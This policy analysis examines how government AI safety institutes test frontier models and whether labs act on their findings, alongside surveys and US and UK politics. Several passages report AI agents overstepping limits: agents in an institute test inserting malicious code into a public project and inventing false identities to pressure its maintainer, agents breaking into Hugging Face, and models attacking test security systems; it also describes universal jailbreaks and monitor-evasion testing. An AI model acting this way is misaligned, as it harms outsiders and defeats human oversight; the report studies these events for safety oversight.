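Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed 2,876 responses to a 2010 survey at 63 American nuclear sites. Workers rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspectors' findings and safety complaints to the regulator.

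Sites with better culture scores tended to have fewer problems. The statistically significant correlations for the overall score ran from about −0.26 to −0.45, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the score and each measure have in common, which was roughly 7 to 20 per cent. The overall score was related to six of the eleven measures in the same year and seven in the next, but only three measures were related to it in both years. It was not related to workers' injuries in either year. These results are useful, but they concern minor problems, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare to study this way.

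Evidence from aviation is weaker. The US Navy has surveyed its aircrew since 2000, and an early analysis found that the faster people finished, the more often they gave the most common answer. O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk*, therefore used 23,442 responses from people who had taken enough time, and only 12 of the 61 questions. They checked whether the answers predicted mishaps that came afterwards, because an accident can itself change how staff rate their organisation.

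Only three survey questions had even limited value for predicting accidents. One gave an unexpected result, with aircrew in the riskier squadrons agreeing more strongly that persistent rule-breakers would damage their careers. O'Connor and colleagues took this as a sign that blame and punishment do little for safety. They had a better chance than most researchers of finding a link between survey answers and accidents, because the Navy had about seven times as many major accidents per flight hour as American commercial airlines in the same decade. *Measuring safety climate in aviation* (O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues, 2011) accepts that airline accidents are too rare to check surveys against, and suggests comparing survey results with the companies' other safety data.

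Hospitals have many more accidents to count. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies and found that in 76 per cent of them, better culture scores went with fewer "adverse events", meaning harm caused by the care and not the illness. This count treats small, weak studies the same as good ones, and an earlier review that pooled the results of ten studies found no significant link. *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?* (Farup, 2015) compared two Norwegian hospital departments and found more adverse events in the one with the better scores.

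In one emergency-department study in the review by Vikan and colleagues, departments with better scores did not have fewer preventable adverse events, but they caught more near misses before these reached a patient. A careful lab might likewise report more incidents than a careless one.

A good score can also be misleading. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with the investigations of a very serious incident there in 2004, and found that the survey had little predictive value. For this reason, some assessors don't rely on questionnaires alone. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* draws on a survey, interviews with managers and focus groups with workers.

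Culture is also difficult to change on purpose, so a new AI institute should not expect quick results. In *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals*, Olsen and Leonardsen (2021) found six studies of attempts to improve patient safety culture, and only one reported a substantial improvement.

### Has anyone surveyed an AI lab in this way?

No AI lab appears to have published a safety-culture survey of its staff. The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 34 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing policies, but it goes to companies rather than their employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that only xAI's framework mentions surveying employees, but that survey is about their forecasts of AI progress. The same assessment gives xAI 75 per cent for a "strong speak-up culture"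 based on the whistleblower protections in its framework. The protections show what xAI's policy is, but only its staff could say whether they feel free to use them.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. The results cover AI workers as a group, so they cannot show whether any particular lab is better or worse than the others, or whether an outside body has helped.

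To allow for those fears, an outside organisation would need to run any proper survey of lab staff and keep individual answers from managers. It should also publish the results, since some American naval commanders shelved their squadrons' safety surveys instead of fixing the problems, according to Navy Times.

Researchers would do better to survey the same teams repeatedly, before and after outside testers arrive, and compare them with teams in the same lab whose models the testers never see. Comparing labs with one another would not work because, with five labs, a correlation between culture scores and incidents would have to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. That is roughly twice the strongest overall correlation at the nuclear sites.

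## What do government institutes do that labs act on?

AISI and CAISI influence labs mostly by testing their models, and to a lesser extent by publishing software, benchmarks and guidance. The evidence is better for testing because testers report a flaw on a particular date and the lab then either fixes it or doesn't, while a lab can follow or ignore published guidance without anyone outside noticing.

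### From the agreement to the published result

Testing rests on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST announced that it planned to work with AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. AISI has since made further agreements, including a research partnership with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. American testing expanded in 2026, although the Trump administration had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive links the reversal to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic called too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. The standards that the American centre would apply remained unclear.

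The institutes test only some models. AISI has focused on those likely to match or surpass the best available. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI tests new models before and after release. Testing before release gives the lab time to fix problems, and testing afterwards covers the product people use.

Testers' access to models has become much deeper. In the spring of 2024, testers could usually only send a model prompts, and none could inspect its training data, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). By the summer of 2025, OpenAI had given AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor users'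 conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared tools and details that they keep from the public.

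Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, for example in a cyber-attack or in work with dangerous chemicals. AISI runs some of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Safeguard tests measure how hard the protections are to defeat. Testers look especially for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a range of forbidden requests. AISI also tests whether models do harmful things that nobody asked for, and in April 2026 it published work on whether they would sabotage AI safety research.

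The testers report to the lab in private. OpenAI and AISI met about once a week in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. Engineers changed the safeguards as findings came in, and the testers tested them again. The lab decides what to do with each finding. When AISI was new, techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, explained that the institute's results would give companies data for their own decisions, rather than a red or green light for a release.

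The public learns less than the labs do. The two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Raconteur, a British business magazine, counted only these two detailed evaluations from AISI, which had also tested 22 models without naming them. AISI published more about named models in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

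### What OpenAI and Anthropic repaired

The companies' 2025 accounts are the best direct evidence that testing changes what labs do. That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to it, and after the release its testers found two previously unreported security flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

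CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its cybersecurity and AI specialists then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. This comes close to an entry in a finding-and-fix log, but the testing took place after the product's release.

In May 2025 AISI, which had already tested OpenAI's models, began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5, which came out in August. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by fixing how it enforced its policies. It also retrained some of its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for forbidden content. OpenAI doesn't say how long the repairs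 took or claim that it fixed every flaw.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get harmful answers from its Claude models. The institutes tested them before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found and improved its detection of others. It restructured the whole safeguard system after one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using the testers' latest jailbreak to improve its defences. The account gives no repair times.

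The redesign is probably the most significant of these changes, because a new architecture affects how a lab protects later models, while a patch removes one flaw.

The companies wrote these accounts, chose the examples and had an interest in looking responsive. The US government endorsed the accounts two weeks later in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), and AISI welcomed them too. Neither institute added its own record of the repairs, and both benefit from appearing useful. The accounts are therefore weaker than evidence from outside the labs and institutes. They are still more credible than a general statement of support, because the testers knew what they had reported and could have contradicted a false description.

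It is harder to say how many of the flaws the labs would have found by themselves. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report flaws through a bug bounty. The institutes probably helped most where finding a flaw took unusual skills, as with ChatGPT Agent. However, OpenAI points out that AISI's special access exposed some failures that a malicious user would have struggled to find, so fixing those may have prevented less harm than you would expect from the number of reports.

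By the end of the 2025 repairs, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to defeat OpenAI's full set of biological safeguards, and developing them triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. In 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. Those protections guard against a different danger, so the result does not mean that the 2025 repairs failed, but it suggests that each new model and safeguard needs testing again.

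The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, also helped Anthropic build a classifier that detects nuclear misuse. Anthropic says the classifier runs on live Claude traffic and that early data suggest it works well. The company planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other labs could copy it.

### Has a finding delayed a release?

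OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have said publicly that an institute's finding delayed a release. When the US government held up some of their models in 2026, CAISI played only a minor part. Testing has had a smaller effect on releases, as OpenAI changed GPT-5's safeguards in response to AISI's reports before the model came out.

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it needed several weeks to strengthen protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. The company had concluded from its own evaluations that Astra met the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It had also drawn lessons from the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's explanation did not mention either institute.

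AISI also tested Astra and reported on 28 September 2026 that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developers' intentions.

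The difference may lie in the scenarios. OpenAI based its test on an incident it already knew about, and a model that behaves well in that setting may not in another. Outside testers are useful for finding such gaps. But AISI published its result almost four weeks after OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards strong enough for release. OpenAI may have seen the finding earlier, though it is not publicly known whether it changed the model in response.

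The lack of delays could mean that testers work alongside engineers for months, so labs can repair most flaws before the launch date. More worryingly, it could mean that labs hand over models so late that only small repairs are feasible. To tell which, we would need to know when testers received each model and when the lab had planned to launch it.

AISI has also started to test systems that the public never uses. In July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies run on their models internally. Release dates would be a poor measure of this work's effect, because a lab can improve an internal monitor at any time.

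### Software, reports and benchmarks

In April 2024, AISI made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use and modify. Inspect lets a researcher send a model a series of prompts, give it tools and have another model grade the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, software for isolating AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and tools for analysing records of what agents did. In June 2026 it released an "Engineering Playbook" with more of the software it uses for its own testing.

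These tools should help small labs most. Their effect on the largest labs is hard to see, because a company can use Inspect without telling anyone. Even if a company announced that it used Inspect, outsiders would learn only that it runs tests with the software.

OpenAI has linked its testing partnerships to a wider effort to set standards. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* refers to a playbook on what outside evaluators should disclose, including the exact system they tested, the tools it had and the checks they made on the results. OpenAI says it applied these principles with AISI and CAISI. The three organisations may therefore be shaping a common method, but it is hard to tell whether the institutes are influencing OpenAI or the reverse.

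AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, combines results from two years of testing. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. However, when it compared two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for some kinds of malicious request. This suggests that a lab can greatly strengthen its safeguards in a short time, though safeguards still vary in quality between models.

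The report also tracks dangerous abilities such as self-replication. AISI tests whether a model has the skills to copy itself to other computers, and success rates on these tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Such figures help officials and may embarrass a lab with weak safeguards. But they aren't evidence of why safeguards improved, and commercial pressure or the labs' own research could account for much of the change.

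CAISSI has used a private company to build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, which sells testing and evaluation services, developed it under a joint research agreement with CAISSI announced in February 2025. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

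Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risks and few benefits, but found no such pattern. Even models that identified a question as possibly dangerous still answered it in most cases. A lab could use this result to retrain a model's refusals, and a later fall in risky answers would be a measurable sign of influence. FedScoop reports no lab making such a change. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes the test more trustworthy but gives labs less information to act on.

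### When AISI's own testing went wrong

In the summer of 2026, AISI found that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge given to seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

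By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so the runs were not fully independent and the figures are a poor guide to how often either model would act this way elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

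AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, as testers often do to measure a model's full ability. It had not told the agents to avoid targeting real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI acknowledges it should have reconsidered the risks of internet access sooner as models improved.

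On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute declared an incident, stopped the related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovery, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, and AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

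AISI then announced three reforms:

- Staff must justify giving agents internet access in a cyber test, and finer controls will limit what the agents can reach.
- New monitoring will follow each evaluation live and be able to block actions outside its scope.
- Test designers must plan for agents that exceed their instructions, and check that the intended solution works.

It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. On 1 October, two months after the incident, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The Astra tests published a few days earlier ran entirely in simulation, so they posed no danger to outsiders.

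The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' new models. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because AISI disclosed its own mistakes and GitHub, where the agents posted the code, confirmed that they had broken its rules.

The incident weakens the assumption that a public tester is automatically more careful than a lab. It also gave the labs useful information about their models. AISI is investigating the behaviour with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

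### Federal advice on incidents

Several labs also reported that their models had escaped test environments that summer. On 16 October CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, aimed mainly at organisations that handle very capable agents before release. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight.

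The Vanguard USA describes practices for five stages:

- Preparation: limit agents' access to what the task needs, test the controls, use outside auditors, and start or resume work only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- Detection: define what each agent may do, and plant hidden markers that reveal when one has gone beyond its limits.
- Response: shut agents down when controls or monitoring fail, and preserve the evidence.
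- Recovery: confirm that the safeguards work before restarting.
- Reporting: meet legal duties, share incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

According to ExecutiveGov, the advice draws on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's experience testing models. Members of a NIST consortium also gave feedback on it. Neither outlet reports that any lab has adopted the practices, though it is early to expect that.

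Even if labs follow the guidance, it will be difficult to tell whether they did so because of it. OpenAI had already isolated its training systems more strictly, tightened network controls and expanded monitoring in August, so meeting those parts of the guidance now wouldn't show that CAISI had influenced it. Better evidence would be a change that labs had not already made, such as regularly reporting near misses to the government. A Senate bill may make reporting harder to attribute to the guidance, since it would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

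### Does voluntary testing suit the companies better than the public?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued in May 2024 that AISI's approach could not give the public adequate assurance. It had interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations, many of whom thought current tests served companies better than the public or regulators. Large technology companies had commercial reasons to focus on performance and on safety problems that could damage their reputations, even when other problems mattered more to society.

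The Institute argued that testing itself has limits. A small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version the public gets. A company could even let testers examine one model and then sell another. The Institute also argued that safety depends on where and how people use a system, which a test of the underlying model cannot capture. UKAuthority summarises the Institute's later, fuller study, *Under the radar?*, as finding that evaluations are useful but insufficient by themselves.

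The Ada Lovelace Institute's other complaint was that AISI lacked power. Three of the four main developers had reportedly failed to give AISI access to their latest models before release. Even with access, AISI could not stop a launch or impose conditions on it. The Institute compared this to a system in which drug companies set their own standards and regulators cannot refuse approval. It called for legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block products that seemed too unsafe. It noted that well-established safety regulators typically cost over £100 million a year to run, so companies might have to pay fees or levies.

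Testing since then has addressed some of these points. In 2025, testers had much more than the ability to send prompts, though neither company lists training data among the things it shared. They also tested repeatedly and after release, which makes it harder for a lab to substitute a different version. For ChatGPT Agent, CAISI tested a finished product. Companies don't always choose the subject, either. Scale says the government chose chemistry for DualChem, and AISI published a finding about Astra that was awkward for OpenAI.

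OpenAI and Anthropic made several repairs in 2025 without any legal order, which contradicts the Ada Lovelace Institute's claim that evaluations are "meaningless" without the power to block a dangerous release. Companies might also share less with an agency that could use the information to stop a launch. Drug companies, however, have to hand over their evidence because regulators can refuse approval, so a legal duty to provide access could solve that problem.

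The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism is stronger when companies' interests diverge from the public's. A lab has good commercial reasons to fix a flaw that lets attackers impersonate its customers, or one that might help someone make a biological weapon. It has much less reason to act on a finding that would cost it months of sales. The documented fixes all concern security or misuse, so they show little about how labs would respond to evidence of other harms, such as unfair treatment of minorities, which the Institute says evaluations are particularly poor at assessing.

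Some labs now accept part of the case for compulsion. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and has called for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems. It might prefer one federal system to many state laws, and it could support rules in general while opposing a power to block releases.

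## How far do government institutes depend on politicians and on the companies they test?

A testing institute without legal powers depends on companies to share their models and on politicians, at home and sometimes abroad, to allow its work. In 2026 the White House stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of models. It also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them.

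### Washington, April to August 2026

CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, had three heads in about four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and left within a week. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported the resignation on 20 July, and the administration gave no reason for it. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

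Meanwhile, officials were arguing about how closely the government should examine new models. In May Trump scrapped a planned order for an extended government review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI, had persuaded him to drop it in a last-minute call, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. A White House team had spent months negotiating the order and consulted industry executives.

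On 2 June Trump signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409. It directed national security officials to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that meets the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government can then ask the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers may refuse, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out that the order expressly creates no licence or approval requirement.

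The director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres take no money from the developers, but the Defense Department sponsors many of them, so they would be less independent of the government than of the labs.

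The White House finished its testing framework by the deadline, according to an official quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the 3 August announcement did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. The secrecy may be reasonable for a test of hacking skills, since publishing the test could help attackers or let labs train for it. But outsiders cannot compare the threshold with what a lab did after meeting it, so they cannot tell whether the framework changes anything.

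The government had used much stronger powers in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model. According to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review, officials had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos. They later learned that about 50 more had received it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access. Then Amazon told the administration about a security flaw in the new model, and the administration imposed export controls three days after the model became widely available. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account.

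The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall joined the talks with Anthropic about restoring access, so the centre had some part in ending them. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a government changing a release, but the testing centre did not cause the change. The warning came from Amazon, and the government's power to act came from export law.

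### When did the public test reports stop?

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to halt its public assessments while the administration carried out an order that Trump had signed the previous week. Trump signed the order on 2 June, so the instruction came no later than the second week of June.

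These accounts are consistent if Congress took two months to react. The date of the last published assessment is less certain. In July NDTV mentioned published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but did not date them.

The halt was supposed to last only while officials put the order into effect, but three months after they finished the framework, AP found that the centre was still not publishing its research. The halt did not cover everything, since the centre published advice on control incidents jointly with the NSA and CISA in October. But it seems to have covered what matters most to outsiders, the results of the centre's tests on particular companies' models.

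White House officials had also told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hindustan Times. A national security memo from early June named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention the centre. In July the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

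### Closer to the president

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October. Its head, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, would report directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would mean White House officials had a say in running it from about April, the month it lost its first director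 of the year.

In November two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It isn't clear whether they were describing the October plan or a separate arrangement.

Critics told AP that the White House might politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings could be changed or muted to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks officials increasingly treat model safety as a matter for secret national security decisions, which pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

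Others argue that staff who work near the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had kept the centre too far from decisions about AI. This argument has some merit, because independence does little for an institute that nobody in power listens to. In June the centre was in the Commerce Department, and the decision to block Anthropic's model was largely made elsewhere.

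Both readings could be right, because a centre can gain influence over officials while losing control of what it tells the public. There is better evidence for the loss, since the centre has stopped publishing assessments and already had little independence from the White House. The gain is still only hoped for, and in November the centre's regular budget was still $10 million a year. If the move does bring influence, Congress or the White House would probably give the centre more money, and officials would probably cite its test results when explaining decisions about releases. Even then, if the centre advised the president privately, outsiders could not check whether its findings had changed a lab's practice.

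### Britain loses access, and gets it back

AISI's larger and more secure budget did not protect its access to American models. The Indian Express reports that AISI wrote, in a letter it published in September, that Anthropic said it was not sharing Mythos 5.1 with any organisation outside the United States.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was also involved in halting the American centre's publications. A senior US official defended the request, saying that the developers were American companies and that this was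 the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company replied when Kelly asked for confirmation.

AISI could presumably still pay to use a company's released models like any other customer, but it could only send prompts to the public version, with all the safeguards on. It would lose the deeper access it had in 2025, and the company's engineers would lose the chance to fix problems before release.

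The official's explanation suggests that the Americans would test first and allies later. Even that delay could defeat the purpose of pre-release testing. If a lab sets aside six weeks for outside testing and the American review takes the full 30 days that the June order allows, AISI would have 12 days left to find flaws, report them and check the fixes.

On 28 September AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. A steady flow of reports can hide a loss of access, because the institute can keep publishing work on models it already had.

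The press reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that month that AISI was working with the US government and testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name every model. According to the Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. If there was one, it lasted from some time before 24 September until about 11 October, too short a time to show whether the labs changed their practices without British testers.

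Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He could hardly promise more, because Britain did not control whether access was withdrawn or restored.

### What an institute can bargain with

An institute with no legal right of access can test only what a company offers and the company's government allows. AISI needs permission from both. CAISI has its government's permission by default, but that government can also stop it from publishing.

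In the two-lab game described earlier, a penalty of 4 deterred carelessness only if an outside body caught more than one careless lab in four. Suppose a tester spots the problem in two of every five careless models it examines. If it examines every model, the expected penalty is 1.6, which is enough to deter carelessness. If it can examine only half, it catches one careless model in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.8, and a lab again does better by being careless. The deterrent is weaker still if the lab chooses which half to show.

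An institute without legal powers must offer labs something they want. It can offer expertise, as when CAISI's testers worked out an attack on ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. It can also improve a lab's reputation, because an official test reassures customers and ministers more than the lab's own test does. Needing the labs' cooperation gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with them, which raises the worry about capture. A lab can also use an institute for protection against a less friendly part of government.

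After the June instruction, OpenAI and other companies spoke to administration officials about the importance of preserving the American centre's power, according to Hindustan Times. Analysts quoted in the same report thought the new process could disrupt companies' release plans if national security officials judged a model risky. The companies may value the centre's skill, but they may also prefer a civilian testing centre that cannot delay a launch to security agencies that might try. These motives are hard to separate, so the companies' support is weak evidence that an institute is either good at its job or too soft on them.

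Labs can also use independent evaluation firms instead of government institutes. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted such firms, but the companies can limit what the firms see or drop them altogether. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what role is left for government testers if labs are encouraged to choose their own. One answer is that a public institute's staff can have security clearances and work on classified threats. They can do so because the institute is part of the state, which is also why politicians can control it.

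### A legal right of access

In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to its source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

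| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets a model | The company agrees | The company agrees and the US government does not object | The company agrees, or the Commission demands access |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | No penalty | A fine |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None | Yes, through the Commission |
| Main political dependence | White House and Commerce Department | British ministers, and the US government for access | European Commission |

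These powers solve only part of the problem. The Act does not require developers to get approval before a release, so the Office may examine a model that people are already using. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it probably would not cover a model that nobody outside the US can use, as AISI described Mythos 5.1. The Commission is also a political body, and its threat to fine an American company is credible only if commissioners are willing to quarrel with the US government. The powers are too new for there to be much evidence of whether commissioners are willing to do so.

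An American right of access would apply in the country where most of the leading labs are based. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A lab would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

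The deadline would prevent an underfunded agency from blocking a release by being slow, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the agency is short of staff. The bill would solve the NSA's access problem but leave CAISI's position unsettled, although the Commerce Department would write the regulations. It would not by itself make findings public.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports plans for investigations into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congress could use these investigations to ask why the centre's assessments stopped. But Trump remains president, so any bill to take the centre out of White House control would need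 his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### People who move between labs and institutes

Testing the most capable models takes skills that few people outside the labs have, so the institutes recruit from the labs. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. People also move from the institutes to the labs, as Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025.

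These are prominent cases and don't show how common such moves are. Neither institute appears to publish how many staff come from labs, how many leave for them, or whether staff test models made by a former employer. With so little data, nobody can say whether such moves make the institutes more lenient.

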